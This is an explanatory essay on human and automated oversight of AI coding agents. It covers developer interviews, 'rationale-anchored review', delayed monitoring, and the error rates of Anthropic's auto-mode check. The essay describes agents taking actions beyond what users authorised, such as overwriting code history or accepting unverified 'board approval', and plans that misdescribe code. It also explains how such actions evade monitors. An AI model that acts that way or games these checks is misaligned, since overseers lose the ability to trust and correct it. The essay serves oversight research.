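Most review of AI work is more routine than an investigation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the details may not hold for other companies or newer agents.

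The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it instructions and limits in advance, often drafted a plan with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. They checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The developers found the code hard to review because there was a lot of it and they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Corrections added to the work, because an agent asked to fix one problem might alter other parts of the code, and the developer then had to review everything again.

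To cope, some developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts can mean relying on the agent's own evidence about its work, because the agent helps to write the plan and may write the tests too. For example, the plan for the database change might describe a script that merges only records with the same tax number, while the code matches surnames. A reviewer who relied on the plan would approve the script.

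*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the AI safety organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, applied methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally. They call the problem rationale-anchored review. An agent submits code with an explanation, and the human reviewer, who reads the explanation before the code or alongside it, tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. The researchers argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

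Advice can also come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents after each session ends, so a reviewer may have already accepted the code when a warning arrives. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. That is quick enough to investigate a pattern of misconduct, but a warning about a script that deletes database rows could arrive after the rows are gone.

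Other problems build up over months. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, their habits become part of the standard by which people and monitors judge new code. A systematic error could end up in the tests meant to catch it. Companies may also remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows. Each decision may be sensible alone, but together they weaken several safeguards.

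Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. Their method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards. Developers in the interviews did rely on agents' plans, which makes the anchoring problem more plausible, but the interviews don't show how many flaws go unnoticed because of it.

### The error rates that makers publish

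Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar effect in an AI reviewer that decides whether a coding agent may carry out a risky action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When its engineers added the explanations and results back, the reviewer performed worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

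The check has two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower step reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, so it is fairly precise. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, nine of which the check missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

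A company can tolerate many more false alarms from this check than from an auditor, because an employee has to spend time on each of the auditor's alarms. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history. The analysis agent made a similar mistake when it accepted "approval from the board" without verifying that whoever gave the approval had the authority to do so.

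In August 2026, Anthropic reported harder tests of the check, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic's engineers had studied.

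An outside test produced a far worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, describes 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage an action could do. Of the 160 actions that reached the AI check, it blocked about 30% of those it should have blocked and 32% of those it should have allowed, so in that test a block was no evidence that an action was dangerous. The scenarios probably contained more ambiguous requests than ordinary work does, and another Claude model did much of the labelling, with some human verification. The result is a reason not to apply Anthropic's 17% figure to every kind of task, though it doesn't refute that figure.

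Published figures for AI code reviewers leave out the share of bugs they miss, which is the number an overseer needs most. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a group of agents that look for bugs in a proposed change, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. When Anthropic used the system on its own code, engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. It reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change, and in 31% of changes of fewer than 50 lines. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that people still decide whether to approve a change.

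These figures are good evidence that the reviewer finds things engineers consider worth reading. But the announcement gives no miss rate, so an overseer can't judge from it how reassured to be when the reviewer finds nothing. The 1% may also understate the share of false findings, because engineers can mark only the findings they recognise as wrong. An engineer who can't evaluate a finding might just accept the suggested fix.

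### What observation and experiments can each show

Observing advisers at work can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Before the Hugging Face incident, an experimenter probably wouldn't have tested whether an AI reader would accept the attackers' approval of one another as an excuse. Observation also shows how people behave when review is only one part of their job, including which shortcuts they take and how much they leave unread.

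Evidence from actual use is weak at measuring what an adviser misses, because someone has to find a missed flaw before it can be counted. It also can't easily separate the adviser's effect from other differences. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those in which people approved the agent's actions and 2.4% of those that used an automated check. But users had chosen which method to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

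Experiments can solve both problems. Researchers who plant flaws in the proposals know how many the adviser missed, and they can assign overseers to different advisers at random. But experiments are less realistic, because participants often have little at stake and researchers may have told the AI to misbehave.

A company could estimate how often an AI critic misses flaws by planting known ones in its ordinary work. It might add 100 flawed database scripts to the review queue over several months, without telling the reviewers or the critic which they were, and block them from running on live data. If the critic missed 17, its estimated miss rate would be 17%, give or take about seven percentage points. That estimate would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and only if the critic couldn't tell the planted scripts from real work.
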